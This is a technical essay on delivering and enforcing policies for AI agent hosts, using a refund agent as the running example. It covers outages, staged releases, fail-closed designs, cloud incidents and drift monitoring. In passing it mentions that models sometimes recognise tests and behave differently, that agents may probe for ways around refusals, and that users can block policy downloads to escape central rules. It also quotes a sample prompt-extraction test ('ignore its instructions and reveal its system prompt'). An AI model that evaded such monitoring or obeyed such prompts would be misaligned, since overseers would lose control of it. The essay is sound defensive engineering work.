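The authority can't directly observe which version a host has applied. TapPass plans a dashboard that shows a desired and an "applied" version for each host, but the "applied" version can only be the one the host last acknowledged. The desired, acknowledged and actually applied versions are normally the same. During an outage they can differ, and the right response depends on which one is wrong.

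### Push, pull and the comparison loop

TapPass plans to combine push, pull and reconciliation. The authority sends out each new policy immediately, hosts also request their policies at regular intervals, and a background loop resends the policy to any host whose acknowledged version differs from the desired one. The loop also lists the hosts that are out of date or disconnected.

A host that is switched off misses a pushed policy, and with push alone, nothing prompts the authority to send it again. With pull alone, an urgent change has to wait for the host's next request. If hosts ask once an hour at evenly spread times, they keep allowing $5,000 refunds for an average of 30 minutes after the company lowers the ceiling. The loop reads only the authority's own records, so it depends on accurate acknowledgements.

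| What happened | Desired | Applied | Acknowledged | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy message got lost | 17 | 15 | 15 | Sends version 17 again, which fixes the problem |
| The acknowledgement got lost | 17 | 17 | 15 | Sends version 17 again, although the host has it |
| The host acknowledged too early | 17 | 17 for some rules, 15 for others | 17 | Nothing |
| An administrator restored an old disk | 17 | 15 | 17 | Nothing |

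A lost acknowledgement is harmless if the host answers the duplicate with its current version number. Regular pull requests detect the restored disk, because the host's next request reports version 15. They don't detect an early acknowledgement, because the policy file on that host is version 17.

### When a host acknowledges too early

In TapPass's design, the host service acknowledges a policy after it has written the file and passed the changes to the enforcement points, but some rules take effect later. File restrictions wait for a container restart, Claude Code rereads its settings at the next prompt, and the interpreter that runs the agent's code loads new limits only when it next starts. TapPass still promises that updates apply "within seconds" everywhere. An interpreter three hours into a job would keep its old limits until the job ended, while the authority's records showed the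 host on version 17.

The host's acknowledgement would be more useful if it listed the policy version at each enforcement point, such as version 17 for network rules and version 15 for file rules. An operator could then see which rules are still old and decide whether to force a restart. If the host instead waited for every enforcement point to change before acknowledging, one slow interpreter would make the whole host look out of date, and the loop would keep sending a policy the host already has.

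*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar distinction in the gateway that PayPal's staff and applications use to reach AI models. When an administrator changes a policy, the gateway's management interface shows the *saved* revision separately from the *enforced* one, so the administrator can see when the change is live. The paper reports that more than 12,000 developers used the gateway as of September 2026.

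A program compiles the saved rules into a bundle, and each copy of the gateway regularly checks for a new bundle. A scheduler rebuilds the bundle whenever the saved rules are newer than the bundle, which covers a failure that TapPass's loop could miss. If the compiler crashed after an operator saved the $500 ceiling, the desired version would stay at 15, and the loop would treat every host as up to date.

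### Missed messages or the latest policy

TapPass describes two ways for a host to catch up. The host can fetch its assigned policy, or, on the push channel, it can report its last version and the authority replays every message since then. Each message contains the complete policy, so the host needs only the latest one.

Replaying every policy version a host missed could do harm. Suppose version 16 raised the refund ceiling to $50,000 by mistake and version 17 corrected it to $500. A host that returns with version 15 would briefly enforce the $50,000 ceiling before applying version 17. It might also restart the agent's container twice.

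Replay is necessary if each message contains only a change, such as "add this address to the blocked list". These messages are smaller than complete policies, but a host that misses one will have the wrong rules from then on. The authority has to store them all, and the host has to apply them in order. Policy files are small enough that sending complete ones is usually better.

A complete policy must repeat every instruction that still applies. If only version 16 included an instruction to delete a stored customer list, a host that went straight from version 15 to 17 would keep the list. The authority should instead include a rule in every version that hosts may not hold the list. Hosts cannot skip changes to the signing keys, however, because they must check each new list of keys against the one before it.

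PayPal's gateway uses complete bundles. Each copy of the gateway includes the label of its current bundle in its request, and downloads a new bundle only if the label has changed. A copy that missed five revisions therefore downloads only one bundle. The authority should still keep old versions so an auditor can find which ceiling applied to a particular refund.

### A two-hour outage in TapPass's design

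Suppose the connection that carries policies to one host fails at 10:00 and returns at 12:00, while the tool broker and the gateway for model calls keep working. The host has policy version 15, and it renewed its tokens and certificate just before the failure.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:05 | Both of the agent's tokens expire, so it can't call its model or its tools |
| 10:20 | The authority signs version 16, valid until 10:25 |
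| 10:40 | The authority signs version 17, valid until 10:45 |
| 11:00 | The host's certificate expires |
| 12:00 | The connection returns |

The expired certificate may keep the host from reconnecting. The authority accepts connections only from hosts with a valid certificate, and the token from the enrolment link works only once. TapPass has the host service "re-auth" to renew its certificate, but doesn't specify which credential the service would use. One of TapPass's acceptance tests requires a host to catch up after an hour offline. If the certificate was already 20 minutes old when the connection failed, it would expire 40 minutes into that test.

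The authority could accept a recently expired certificate for renewal only, but a thief who had copied the certificate and its private key could then renew it too. A better option is to keep a separate renewal key in the host's security chip, because an attacker can't copy the key out.

The stored policy messages have expired too. The host service rejects any message past its expiry date, so it would reject the original messages for versions 16 and 17 if they were resent. The authority has to sign version 17 again with new dates. The version number can stay the same, because the host last applied version 15.

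A safe return then goes as follows.

1. The host authenticates and reports version 15.
2. The authority signs version 17 with new dates and sends it.
3. The host applies it at every enforcement point, and restarts the container if necessary.
4. The host acknowledges version 17.
5. Only then does the authority issue new tokens, and the agent resumes.

For longer absences, TapPass tentatively favors keeping missed versions for 24 hours and then requiring the host to enrol again. An operator would create a new single-use link, and the machine's owner would have to use it within 15 minutes. A laptop closed on Friday evening would have to be enrolled again every Monday. If the authority were down for more than a day, all 10,000 hosts would have to enrol again, which at two minutes each is about 333 hours of work. The company could automate enrolment, but an attacker who took over the automation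 could enrol their own machines.

If the authority sends only the latest policy, it doesn't need a 24-hour limit on stored messages. A limit can still make sense because somebody may have stolen or sold a machine that has been away for months. A limit of several weeks would cover that risk without affecting machines that are away only for a weekend or holiday.

### Refunds interrupted by the outage

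TapPass would let a call under way finish under the old policy and apply the new policy to the next call. But many tasks take several calls. Suppose the agent marks a $3,000 refund as paid in the customer's record at 10:04, and its tokens expire before it calls the payment service. At 12:00 the host receives version 17 of the policy, which forbids the payment. The record now shows a refund that the customer never received. This would not have happened if either policy had applied to the whole task. The company could have the agent make the payment before it updates the record, or hand interrupted tasks to a person.

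An agent may also repeat an action that succeeded. If the payment service paid a $480 refund just before the outage but its reply was lost, the agent may try again at 12:00. Each payment is below $500, so the policy allows both. The usual remedy is to give each refund its own identifier, so the payment service can recognise the second request as a duplicate.

A log can help staff find interrupted actions. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a design for regulated finance in which software writes one record before a tool runs and another after it finishes. If the second record is missing, the action was probably interrupted.

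Restarting a container to apply new file restrictions can also interrupt work. PayPal has this problem with customers' voice calls, which can last 30 minutes. Before PayPal replaces a copy of its proxy, the copy stops taking new calls and waits up to an hour for current ones to end. Sasidharan and colleagues report more than ten software releases during live voice traffic without a dropped call. An agent host could likewise wait for work to finish, but the old file restrictions would stay in force for up to an hour, so operators need a way to restart immediately in an emergency.

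### When all the hosts return at once

If the authority failed, all 10,000 hosts may reconnect within seconds of its return. Each host needs to authenticate, receive a policy, acknowledge it and get new tokens, which makes 40,000 exchanges. If the authority can handle 500 exchanges a second, it needs 80 seconds to complete them all. If hosts give up after 15 seconds and start again, the authority uses much of its capacity on requests that hosts have abandoned, and it may never catch up. Recovery can take much longer than the repair, as it did after the AWS outage of October 2025.

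Random delays reduce the surge. If each host waits a random time of up to five minutes before it reconnects, the load falls to about 133 exchanges a second, but the average agent stays stopped for another two and a half minutes. Renewals need random timing too. Without it, hosts that reconnect within a ten-second period would all renew within a similar period 150 seconds later, at 1,000 renewals a second instead of the usual 67.

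Hosts should also limit their retries. PayPal's gateway retries a failed model call at most once, and only if the connection failed or the service was unavailable, so that retries don't add load to a provider already having problems.

### Stopping, continuing or keeping the last good policy

While a host can't get the current policy, its agent can stop (fail closed), continue without the central rules (fail open), or continue under the last policy the host received.

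Failing closed prevents an attacker from keeping an agent working under old rules by cutting its connection. It also limits how long any working host can use an old policy. The main objection is that a fault at the authority stops every agent in the company, and an attacker who can only disrupt the network can do the same. Staff may also switch off a control that keeps stopping their work.

A company can partly answer that objection by making the authority very reliable. PayPal's gateway rejects requests when its control service is unavailable, yet Sasidharan and colleagues report 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. PayPal runs the gateway in several regions and starts a full set of new control-service copies before it stops the old ones. Smaller companies may not be able to afford this.

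Failing open keeps agents working and can be acceptable where another control still applies, such as a limit set by the payment service. But it also lets anyone who can block the policy download remove the central rules. On a laptop, that includes the user, who may need to block only one network address.

Keeping the last good policy avoids both extremes and is reasonable when rules change slowly. But a new machine has no earlier policy to fall back on, and hosts are left open to a freeze attack. The missed change may also be urgent. If the company lowered the refund ceiling from $5,000 to $500 because criminals were exploiting large refunds, two more hours at the old ceiling could be very expensive. A time limit on the old policy reduces this risk.

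TapPass's main design fails closed. In a separate readiness analysis, TapPass lists customers' inability to choose what happens as a gap, and argues that neither stopping agents nor leaving them ungoverned is right unless the customer has chosen it. It proposes letting customers choose whether to fail closed, continue on a stored policy, or continue and log. The sample configuration keeps a stored policy for 300 seconds.

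PayPal decides separately for each kind of failure.

| What fails in PayPal's gateway | What happens |
|---|---|
| The check on who may use a model | The gateway refuses the request |
| The check for sensitive data, where a use case requires one | The gateway doesn't send the request |
| The service that collects usage metrics | Requests continue |
| Loading a new policy bundle | The last good revision stays in force |
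| Loading the configuration at startup | The gateway refuses to start |

A gateway that can't load a new bundle can still check requests against the rules it has, but it has no basis for allowing any request if it can't run the check. An agent host could similarly treat some actions differently from others. The refund agent might keep answering questions about orders under the last good policy for a day, but stop issuing refunds after five minutes.

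### Claude Code

If Claude Code can't fetch a company's central settings at startup, it uses the settings stored after the last successful fetch and warns the user in interactive sessions. The stored copy doesn't seem to expire by default. On a machine that has never fetched the settings, Claude Code starts without them, although rules installed through device management still apply. When a developer signs in at startup, as on a first run, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the settings before it opens the session. If the settings take longer, or if the developer doesn't sign in at startup, a session on a machine without a stored copy runs without them until they arrive.

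Claude Code waits for the server to confirm some stored settings before applying them. These include proxy addresses, trusted certificates, server addresses and login credentials. Anthropic does this to protect the request that fetches settings. If Claude Code applied these values at startup, an attacker who had added their own proxy and certificate to the stored file could intercept that request and confirm the forged settings. Because Claude Code ignores the unconfirmed values, it can reach the real server and replace the file.

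This protection causes trouble for companies whose computers can reach Anthropic only through a proxy. If the proxy's address is only in the central settings, Claude Code can't use it to fetch those settings. Anthropic tells these companies to set the proxy on each machine.

If a company turns on the `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting, Claude Code exits at startup unless it gets fresh settings from the server. The option is stored with the other settings, so it also applies at later startups, and an administrator can install it on the device to cover the first one. If Anthropic's server is unreachable, nobody in the company can start Claude Code, although users can still run the login commands. For some company accounts, Anthropic can also require current or recently stored settings before a session starts.

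The option controls startup, so a session that is already open can apparently continue when its hourly fetches fail. Anthropic also warns that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a change. Most changes apply without a restart, but some, such as a new choice of model, take effect only at the next launch.

A fetched policy may also take effect only in part. If some entries are invalid, Claude Code drops them or replaces them with stricter values, and applies the rest. PayPal's gateway instead keeps the whole previous revision when a reload fails. Claude Code's approach lets an urgent rule take effect despite a typo elsewhere in the file, but it can produce a combination of rules that nobody reviewed.

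To confirm delivery, Anthropic has the administrator ask a user to restart Claude Code or run a diagnostic command. The command reports whether the settings loaded, whether the fetch failed, and whether a stored copy still applies. That works for a few machines, but it doesn't show the administrator which version each of 10,000 machines has acknowledged.

### Codex

OpenAI's documentation and source code differ on what Codex does when it can't fetch a company's requirements. According to the documentation from June 2026, Codex applies them on a "best-effort basis" and continues without them if the download fails and it has no valid stored copy. But in a copy of the source code from spring 2026, both the code and OpenAI's comments show that Codex doesn't continue in that case for Business and Enterprise accounts. It makes up to five attempts within 15 seconds, then returns an error instead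 of loading the configuration.

The history of the code explains most of the conflict. The version OpenAI (2026) added on 30 January failed open, and its description listed failing closed as future work. On 27 February OpenAI made the command-line program fail closed and planned to do the same for the app server, which other programs use to run Codex. On 13 March OpenAI made Codex report an error when a conversation can't start or resume because the requirements failed to load, which suggests that the app server was also failing closed by then.

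The June documentation therefore probably describes the January behaviour. OpenAI could have changed the code again since the spring, so these sources don't establish how Codex behaves in December 2026. An administrator can find out by deleting the stored copy on a test machine, blocking the download and then starting Codex.

The spring code failed closed only in some cases. A stored copy of the requirements was valid for 30 minutes, and Codex used it at startup without contacting the server. A background job downloaded the requirements every five minutes, but it updated only the stored copy, so a running session seems to have kept the rules it started with. The check also applied only to users signed in with an eligible ChatGPT account, so anyone else got no central requirements, even when the server was working.

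One path in that code still failed open. If the stored copy had a valid signature but Codex couldn't parse the rules inside, Codex continued as if the company had set no rules. This could happen if an older version of Codex read a copy saved by a newer one.

### When the authority itself is behind

A host can have the version the authority wants and still apply a rule the company has abandoned. Guda and colleagues report such a case at a company that used agents to check the identity of new customers for a consumer credit product. The agents looked up the company's rules in a document store that still contained a superseded policy, so they kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. An internal audit, rather than a security test, found the problem.

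Guda and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the cause. In their summary table, they attribute the failure to a delay in getting a person's approval for new policy documents, but elsewhere they describe the approval step as a remedy introduced after the failure. Either way, the agents follow the old policy until a person approves the new one. The company handled about 100 cases a day before it introduced agents, and at that rate a three-day wait would affect up to 300 customers.

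The comparison loop can't detect a delay between proposing a policy change and approving it. Suppose a manager decides at 09:00 to lower the refund ceiling and a colleague approves the change at 15:00. Until the approval, the desired, applied and acknowledged version numbers are all 15, so the dashboard shows no problem. To measure the delay, the authority would also have to record when somebody proposed the change.

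In Guda and colleagues' reference design, each policy document has an effective date and an expiry date, which can help limit the delay. If the old policy expires on the day the new one should take effect, and nobody has approved the new one by then, the software finds no current policy and sends the case to a person. Refunds could work the same way. If version 15's ceiling expired on the date set for the change and the new version was approved late, refunds would go to staff in the meantime, and the agent would not keep paying up to $5,000.

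## Releasing a validly signed policy that may be wrong

Even an authority that keeps up with the company's decisions can send out a faulty policy. Suppose an operator accidentally clears the ceiling field while editing the refund rules, and the authority signs the result as version 18. The signature is valid, 18 is higher than 17, and the policy hasn't expired, so every host accepts it. One program may treat the blank field as zero and refuse all refunds, another may treat it as "no limit", and a third may crash. At TapPass's target speed, all 10,000 hosts could have the faulty policy before the operator notices the mistake.

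The correction, version 19, can travel just as fast, but only to hosts that can still receive it. If the host service crashes whenever it reads version 18, it will crash again after every restart, because version 18 is the policy on its disk. It may crash each time before it can fetch version 19.

### Two faulty updates that spread quickly

Google Cloud had a failure of this kind on 12 June 2025. Its Service Control system checks customers' requests against quotas, using policies stored in a database. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), a policy change contained unintended blank fields, and the database copied the change around the world within seconds. Service Control then crashed repeatedly in every region.

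Google had released the code one region at a time, but this didn't expose its inability to handle the blanks, because the code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. Google also hadn't put the code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for a few projects at a time. According to the copy of the report on Ventrata's status page, a flag would have allowed Google to catch the problem in staging. According to Google's first account of the recovery, relayed in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, engineers bypassed the quota check and most regions recovered within two hours, but one took much longer because its policy database became overloaded.

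Cloudflare, whose servers carry and protect traffic for many websites, had a similar outage on 18 November 2025. Its servers use a machine-learning model to detect requests from bots. The model uses a file that lists traits of requests. A database query generates this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) reported that a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate rows. This increased the number of traits in the file from about 60 to more than 200. The servers' software could accept at most 200, so it crashed.

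At first the query produced both good and bad files, depending on which part of the database it ran on. The network kept recovering and failing, which led engineers to suspect an attack. About three hours after the first errors, they stopped generating new files, sent out an earlier one by hand and restarted the software. Some customers were still on an older version of that software, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots would have blocked many people as well. In a policy system, a failure like this, without a crash, could take longer to notice.

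### Checks before release

A schema check tests whether a file has every required field and whether each value has the right type and is within set limits. If the schema required a refund ceiling between $1 and $10,000, the authority would reject the blank one before signing. Similar checks would probably have stopped both faulty updates. After its outage, Cloudflare said it would check files from its own systems as strictly as files from users. Hosts should repeat the check, because a host with older software may have a lower limit than the authority expects.

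A policy can pass schema validation even if the operator entered $5 instead of $500. To find such mistakes, the authority can apply the new rules to recorded actions and compare the results with those of the old rules. If version 17 blocked 0.2% of last week's refunds and version 18 would block 90%, the operator should recheck version 18.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber checks its customer-facing agents. A language model compares user requests and agent replies with written lists of what each agent may and may not do. It doesn't check the agents' tool calls. Before Uber releases a changed list, it tests the list on clear-cut cases, on attacks and difficult borderline cases, and on samples of real traffic, and the list must meet fixed thresholds on all three sets. Uber leaves the examples that prompted a change and their near-duplicates out of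 the test, because otherwise the test might show only that somebody had fixed the known cases.

The old rules may have been wrong, so a new decision that differs from the old one isn't necessarily an error. For real traffic, Uber uses a stronger model to judge each example without giving it the guardrail's decision. People then review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements.

### Running a policy without enforcing it

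The next step is an unenforced trial, or shadow mode, in which software applies both the old and new policies to current actions but enforces only the old one. Uber tests each new list this way on a sample of live traffic, then enforces it on a limited scale before making it the active list. It uses the same fixed copy throughout, so nobody can test one list and release another. A person must approve every activation.

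An agent host could do the same with version 18, but it must not record the trial policy as applied, or it would later reject version 18 as a duplicate.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a trial adds. It tested a seven-stage process for replacing the skills of a simulated robot arm, such as grasping an object. Each new version had to pass compatibility checks, isolated tests and a shadow run before it could control the arm. The compatibility checks stopped 18 of 24 deliberately faulty versions and none of the 18 good ones. Of the regressions found in the next two stages, the isolated tests caught 60% and the shadow run caught 40%. The isolated tests missed every case in which a skill became unstable and kept retrying.

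When the researchers activated every new version, 60% of activations in the final round were unsafe, compared with none under the full process. The full process completed fewer tasks (67.4% against 72.9%), but the difference could be due to chance.

Real mistakes may be harder to catch, because the researchers designed their faults to match the kinds of compatibility that the process checks. In another experiment, the process caught every faulty version but apparently also rejected more than half of the good ones. (The paper labels this figure false acceptance, but the process can't have accepted faulty versions if it caught them all.) A company would soon be tempted to skip checks that rejected so many good policies.

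### Starting with a few hosts

An unenforced trial can't show how agents respond to new refusals. If version 18 lowered the refund ceiling, for example, agents might start giving out gift cards instead. To find out, the company has to enforce the policy somewhere, and it can limit the damage by starting with 100 of its 10,000 hosts.

A mistake in the policy may not show up quickly in a small group of hosts. If each host handles 100 refunds a day, 100 hosts handle about 417 an hour, so a mistake that affects one refund in 1,000 has only a 34% chance of appearing in the first hour, but is almost certain to appear within a day. The group should also include every kind of agent and operating system the company uses, because each installation gets its own compiled policy.

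| Mistake in version 18 | Schema check | Recorded actions | Unenforced trial | Enforcement on 100 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank ceiling | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| $5 instead of $500 | Missed if the schema allows $5 | Found | Found | Found |
| $50,000 instead of $500 | Found if the schema's maximum is lower | Found if the records include refused refunds | Found if somebody asks for a large refund | Found if refund totals rise |
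| Agents replace refunds with gift cards | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found if the company tracks gift cards |

During a staged release, the authority has to record a separate desired version for each group of hosts. Otherwise its reconciliation loop would send version 18 to all of them.

The authority can also halt a release automatically if errors, refusals or refund totals leave their normal range. This works only if each stage lasts longer than it takes to detect a problem. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change overloaded the safety filter that supports all of Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reported that automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes. Customers had errors for almost two hours, until engineers restored the old configuration and added capacity. If a release had ten-minute stages, an alert after 17 minutes would arrive during the second stage.

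The halt should trigger on unusually few refusals as well as unusually many. A ceiling mistakenly set at $50,000 causes no errors and reduces refusals, so it looks like an improvement on those measures.

### Keeping the last good policy

After a halt, the authority can send the old rules again under a higher version number. A host whose service keeps crashing may not be able to receive them, so each host should keep its previous policy on disk until the new one has worked for a few minutes. If the service crashes three times in a row on version 18, it can start with version 17 and report the failure, but it should still remember 18 as its highest version.

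This exception could let an attacker who can crash the service bring back the previous refund ceiling, so it should end once version 18 has worked. If the authority has marked a policy as urgent, the host should stop the agent rather than return to the previous policy.

Companies also need to test the return to an old version. In Qin and colleagues' simulations, it succeeded in only about 80% of attempts.

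### When a restriction is urgent

Suppose criminals are using $5,000 refunds to steal $20,000 an hour, and the company wants to lower the ceiling to $500. If it enforces the new ceiling on 1% of hosts for an hour, then on 10% for another hour, and then everywhere, it loses about $37,800 during those two hours. Immediate release avoids this loss but exposes every host to a possible mistake. If a faulty release to all hosts would cost $2 million, immediate release is cheaper only if the chance of a fault is below about 2%.

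Cloudflare had another outage during urgent security work on 5 December 2025. To protect customers from a critical flaw in React, a widely used web framework, it was gradually enlarging the memory buffer in which its firewall inspects requests. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Because the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, engineers turned it off through a separate system that reaches all servers within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

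The tool tested new rules before their public release, but it ran inside the software that handled real requests. Engineers had used the same off switch successfully in earlier incidents, though never on this type of rule. This time the switch triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years, affecting customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. The change took about a minute to reach the whole network, and automated alerts came two minutes later, too late for an automatic halt to stop the spread. Cloudflare said it would extend gradual release and health checks to this kind of configuration.

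One possible answer is to release a policy to every host at once if it only adds restrictions, and in stages if it permits anything new. A policy that only adds restrictions allows no action that the old policy refused, so a mistake in it can't give an agent any new power. A compiler can check this for spending limits and lists of addresses, but not for rules that a language model interprets, like Uber's, because a new wording may change decisions in either direction.

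A restriction can still block the wrong things. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that checks agents' actions, from screen taps to tool calls, just before they take effect. The researchers added rules while the system was in use, such as one against copying phone numbers from the contacts list into calendar entries. In the six core tests, the new rules blocked the intended actions without any change to the agents. Across all 30 tests, the system made the right decision in 27. The three failures came from how the rules matched data, not from how the system delivered the rules. For example, a short number could match part of a stored phone number, so a rule like the calendar one might stop an agent from entering a room number, and fast delivery would spread that error to every host.

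Pal and colleagues measured a similar drawback on a benchmark with four kinds of agents. Adding a list of forbidden requests and replies to their best list of permitted ones reduced the share of unacceptable messages that got through from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. Uber's rate of false blocks in production is below 1%, but its shared list of attack patterns carries the same kind of risk because each new entry applies to every agent.

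Some restrictions do more serious harm. Suppose the company learns that attackers have broken into its payment provider, and it blocks the provider's address on all hosts. The agents can no longer issue fraudulent refunds, but they also can't block customers' stolen cards, because those requests go to the same address. Although the new policy only removes permissions, it lets thieves keep spending until somebody notices, causing losses that the old policy would have prevented.

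The company should therefore not send a policy everywhere at once just because it only restricts. It should also confirm that the policy still allows protective actions, such as blocking a card, and uses only kinds of rules the company has changed this way before. Even then, it should first enforce the policy on 100 hosts for five minutes. In the fraud example, that delay costs about $1,650, and an alert as fast as Cloudflare's in December would arrive while 99% of hosts still had the old policy.

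Loosening a rule can be urgent too. If an operator lowers the ceiling to $5 by mistake, releasing the correction in stages would leave most customers without refunds for hours. The authority could make an exception when the corrected rules have the same hash as those in force just before the mistake, since they have already passed every stage. It should require a second person's approval, because otherwise someone who had taken over an operator's account could use the exception to undo an urgent restriction.

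## Behavioural baselines and what counts as drift

A staged release can show how agents react to a new policy in its first hours. An agent's behaviour can also change months later, even while its host enforces the right policy. For example, the refund agent's average refund under version 17 might climb from $60 to $450. If every refund stayed below the $500 ceiling, no enforcement point would refuse any of them.

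*Behavioural drift* is a lasting departure of an agent's actions from its *baseline*, a record of how it normally acts. *Configuration drift* is a difference between the settings a host should have and those it has. TapPass uses "drift" for both. Its reconciliation loop marks an agent as drifted when its host hasn't acknowledged the latest policy, while its planned drift monitor compares an agent's actions with a baseline. Resending version 17 of a policy fixes a host that is still on version 15, but it doesn't help when an agent's refunds are rising on a host that already has version 17.

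### Changes that look alike

| What changed | Example | Does sending the same policy again help? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on the host | A restored disk brings back version 15 | Yes |
| The agent's prompt or tools | A developer tells the agent to be more generous | Only if the policy covers that setting |
| The underlying model | The provider updates the model without changing its name | No |
| The tasks | A faulty product leads more customers to ask for large refunds | No, and the agent may be working correctly |
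| One action | The agent pays a single fraudulent refund | No, though a stricter policy might prevent the next one |

A lasting change in the policy, prompt, model or tasks can cause behavioural drift. A single bad action, however serious, isn't drift, because the agent's usual behaviour stays the same. An agent that has overpaid customers since its first day hasn't drifted either. Sharif accepts that AEBA, the proposed format for agent records, can't detect malicious behaviour that always stays within the agent's baseline.

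KYA, the governance system that Quadri describes, checks for configuration drift by hashing 18 fields of an agent's definition, including its prompt, model, tools and access level. It leaves out counters and timestamps, so the hash stays the same from one run to the next. If the hash doesn't match the approved one, KYA lists the changed fields for an operator to review. The hash changes whether someone corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt or adds an instruction to approve every refund. A mismatch therefore shows that the definition changed, but not whether the agent will act differently.

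Quadri also lists changes that this detector misses. The provider may release a new version of the model, a tool may return different data, or somebody may change the documents that the agent searches. In each case, all 18 fields can stay the same. To detect such changes, KYA needs either evidence from the running agent, such as attempts to use unapproved tools, or a separate evaluation of its answers.

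KYA's own check for behavioural drift covers only human supervision. It records how much supervision each run was supposed to have and how much it actually had. If an operator configured an agent for "hybrid" supervision but the agent runs without human supervision 90% of the time, KYA flags the gap. The check wouldn't detect other changes in behaviour, such as a rise in the average refund.

Configuration drift often has ordinary causes. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* mentions a safety setting that somebody changed during an incident and an experiment that nobody reversed. AWS recommends keeping the approved settings under version control and correcting deviations automatically, which works because the correct values are on file. Behavioural drift, such as an average rising from $60 to $450, can't be corrected by restoring a stored value, so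 somebody has to find out why it happened.

### Four sources of a baseline

A company can take a baseline from tests before deployment, the agent's observed behaviour in production, the behaviour of similar agents or the agent's declared purpose, and each of these can mislead in a different way.

Tests can provide a baseline before the agent is deployed. TapPass' *Probe* describes a plan to run adversarial test cases against the agent in a temporary sandbox, under the policy the company intends to use. The results would show which tools the agent uses, how often, with what kinds of arguments and for how long. But the sample test is a prompt to ignore its instructions and reveal its system prompt. A baseline made mostly from such tests would reflect how the agent behaves under attack, so normal work would look like drift on the first day and a real attack might look normal.

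TapPass does plan to include some legitimate requests, to find policies that are too strict. Another problem is that the largest planned library has only about 50 tests, so a tool that the agent needs in 1% of sessions has about a 60% chance of never appearing in them. Recent models also sometimes identify a session as a likely test, so their behaviour in tests may not represent their behaviour in production. Replaying recorded customer requests would give a more realistic picture of ordinary work than adversarial tests, though models might still identify the replays as likely tests.

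A baseline can be built from production data instead of artificial tests. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data, such as tool choice, completed tasks and how often the agent hands a case to a person. If no tests ran before deployment, TapPass tentatively prefers seven days of production data plus an operator's confirmation. Until the operator confirms the baseline, alerts are only advisory.

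A baseline recorded from the agent's own behaviour includes anything the agent was already doing wrong. If the agent has been paying false claims since its launch, the monitor will treat those payments as normal. A short recording period can also be unrepresentative. A week in early December, for example, won't include the returns that follow Christmas. Before confirming a baseline, the operator should read a sample of the agent's decisions, because a chart of tool calls won't show whether the refunds were justified.

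Data from similar agents can help when an agent is too new to have a history. According to its documentation, *agentnorm*, a Python package for detecting unusual agent behaviour, borrows data from other agents on the volume and order of actions and on the use of new tools. It doesn't borrow data on run length, because an agent that sorts requests may make three calls while one that writes reports makes forty. Instead, it reports that it isn't calibrated for run length yet.

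AEBA calls such a set of agents a peer group and requires a recognised authority to sign the list of members. Without this rule, an attacker could place a compromised agent in a group with a looser baseline. Peer comparison fails when the whole group changes together, as it might after a model update, because each agent still resembles the others.

A declared purpose records what the company wants from the agent, which none of the other sources can establish. In TapPass' *Behavioral Pacts. Practical Guide*, the owner writes a "pact" that lists the agent's purpose, intended tools, expected cost and the most sensitive data it should need. The pact is separate from the policy, which determines what the agent may do. In TapPass' example, a developer extends a customer support agent to answer questions about staff salaries. The policy permits confidential data, so it blocks nothing. But the pact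 lists internal data, a less sensitive class, as the most sensitive the agent should need, and an alert reports that 23 of 150 calls went beyond it.

A pact can also prevent a false alarm. TapPass describes an agent that tests defences against prompt injection. The policy blocks 38% of its calls, which would look alarming if its owner hadn't declared an expected rate of 40%.

These are illustrations rather than results, and a pact covers only what its writer thought to include. An average refund of $450 breaks no term of a pact that doesn't mention amounts. TapPass can suggest a pact after scanning the agent's code for the tools it can use, but if a developer left an unnecessary tool in the code, the suggested pact would list it as expected. A pact also replaces the part of TapPass's health score that measures whether an agent is consistent with its own past, so the score might no longer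 reflect a slow change. A separate drift check would still compare the agent with its past.

For the refund agent, production data is probably the best source of baselines for ordinary quantities such as refunds per day. The company still needs to state the agent's purpose so that it can judge whether the observed behaviour is what it wanted.

### The six TapPass signals

TapPass plans to watch six signals. The refund examples below show what each might reveal, along with a harmless explanation for the same change.

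| Signal | Possible problem | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tool calls | The agent deletes records ten times as often as before | The company asked it to clear old accounts |
| Shape of arguments | Refund requests contain a new kind of account number | The payment service changed its format |
| Session length | The agent is stuck, or an attacker is leading it through a long conversation | Customers have more complicated problems |
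| Detections of personal data or secrets | Hidden instructions are making the agent reveal customer records | Staff made the detector stricter |
| Attempts to use unknown tools | The agent is looking for a way around a refusal | A tool server renamed its tools |
| The same change on several hosts | The model provider or a shared prompt changed | A sale brought in different requests everywhere |

None of these signals clearly covers the rise from $60 to $450. Both amounts are numbers in the same field, so the recorded shape of the arguments stays the same unless TapPass includes the size of the number. The signals also omit who receives the money. AEBA's minimum baseline includes how concentrated payments are among recipients, which would change if half the refunds started going to one account.

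TapPass's signals also don't measure the quality of the agent's work. AWS argues that subtle drift first appears in measures such as output quality, tool choice and how often an agent asks a person for help. Tool calls can look ordinary even when the result is wrong. Datadog's *Profiling coding agents via tool calls* reports that about 30% of misaligned runs in its tests looked normal until someone compared their outputs.

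### Linking a baseline to versions

A new policy is meant to change how agents behave. Suppose an agent handled 100 refunds a day under version 15, of which 95 averaged $60 and five averaged $2,000, for an overall average of $157. Version 17 makes the agent pass the five large refunds to staff, so its average falls to $60. If the monitor kept using the old baseline, it would report a 62% drop on every host with this pattern, even though the agents were doing what the company wanted.

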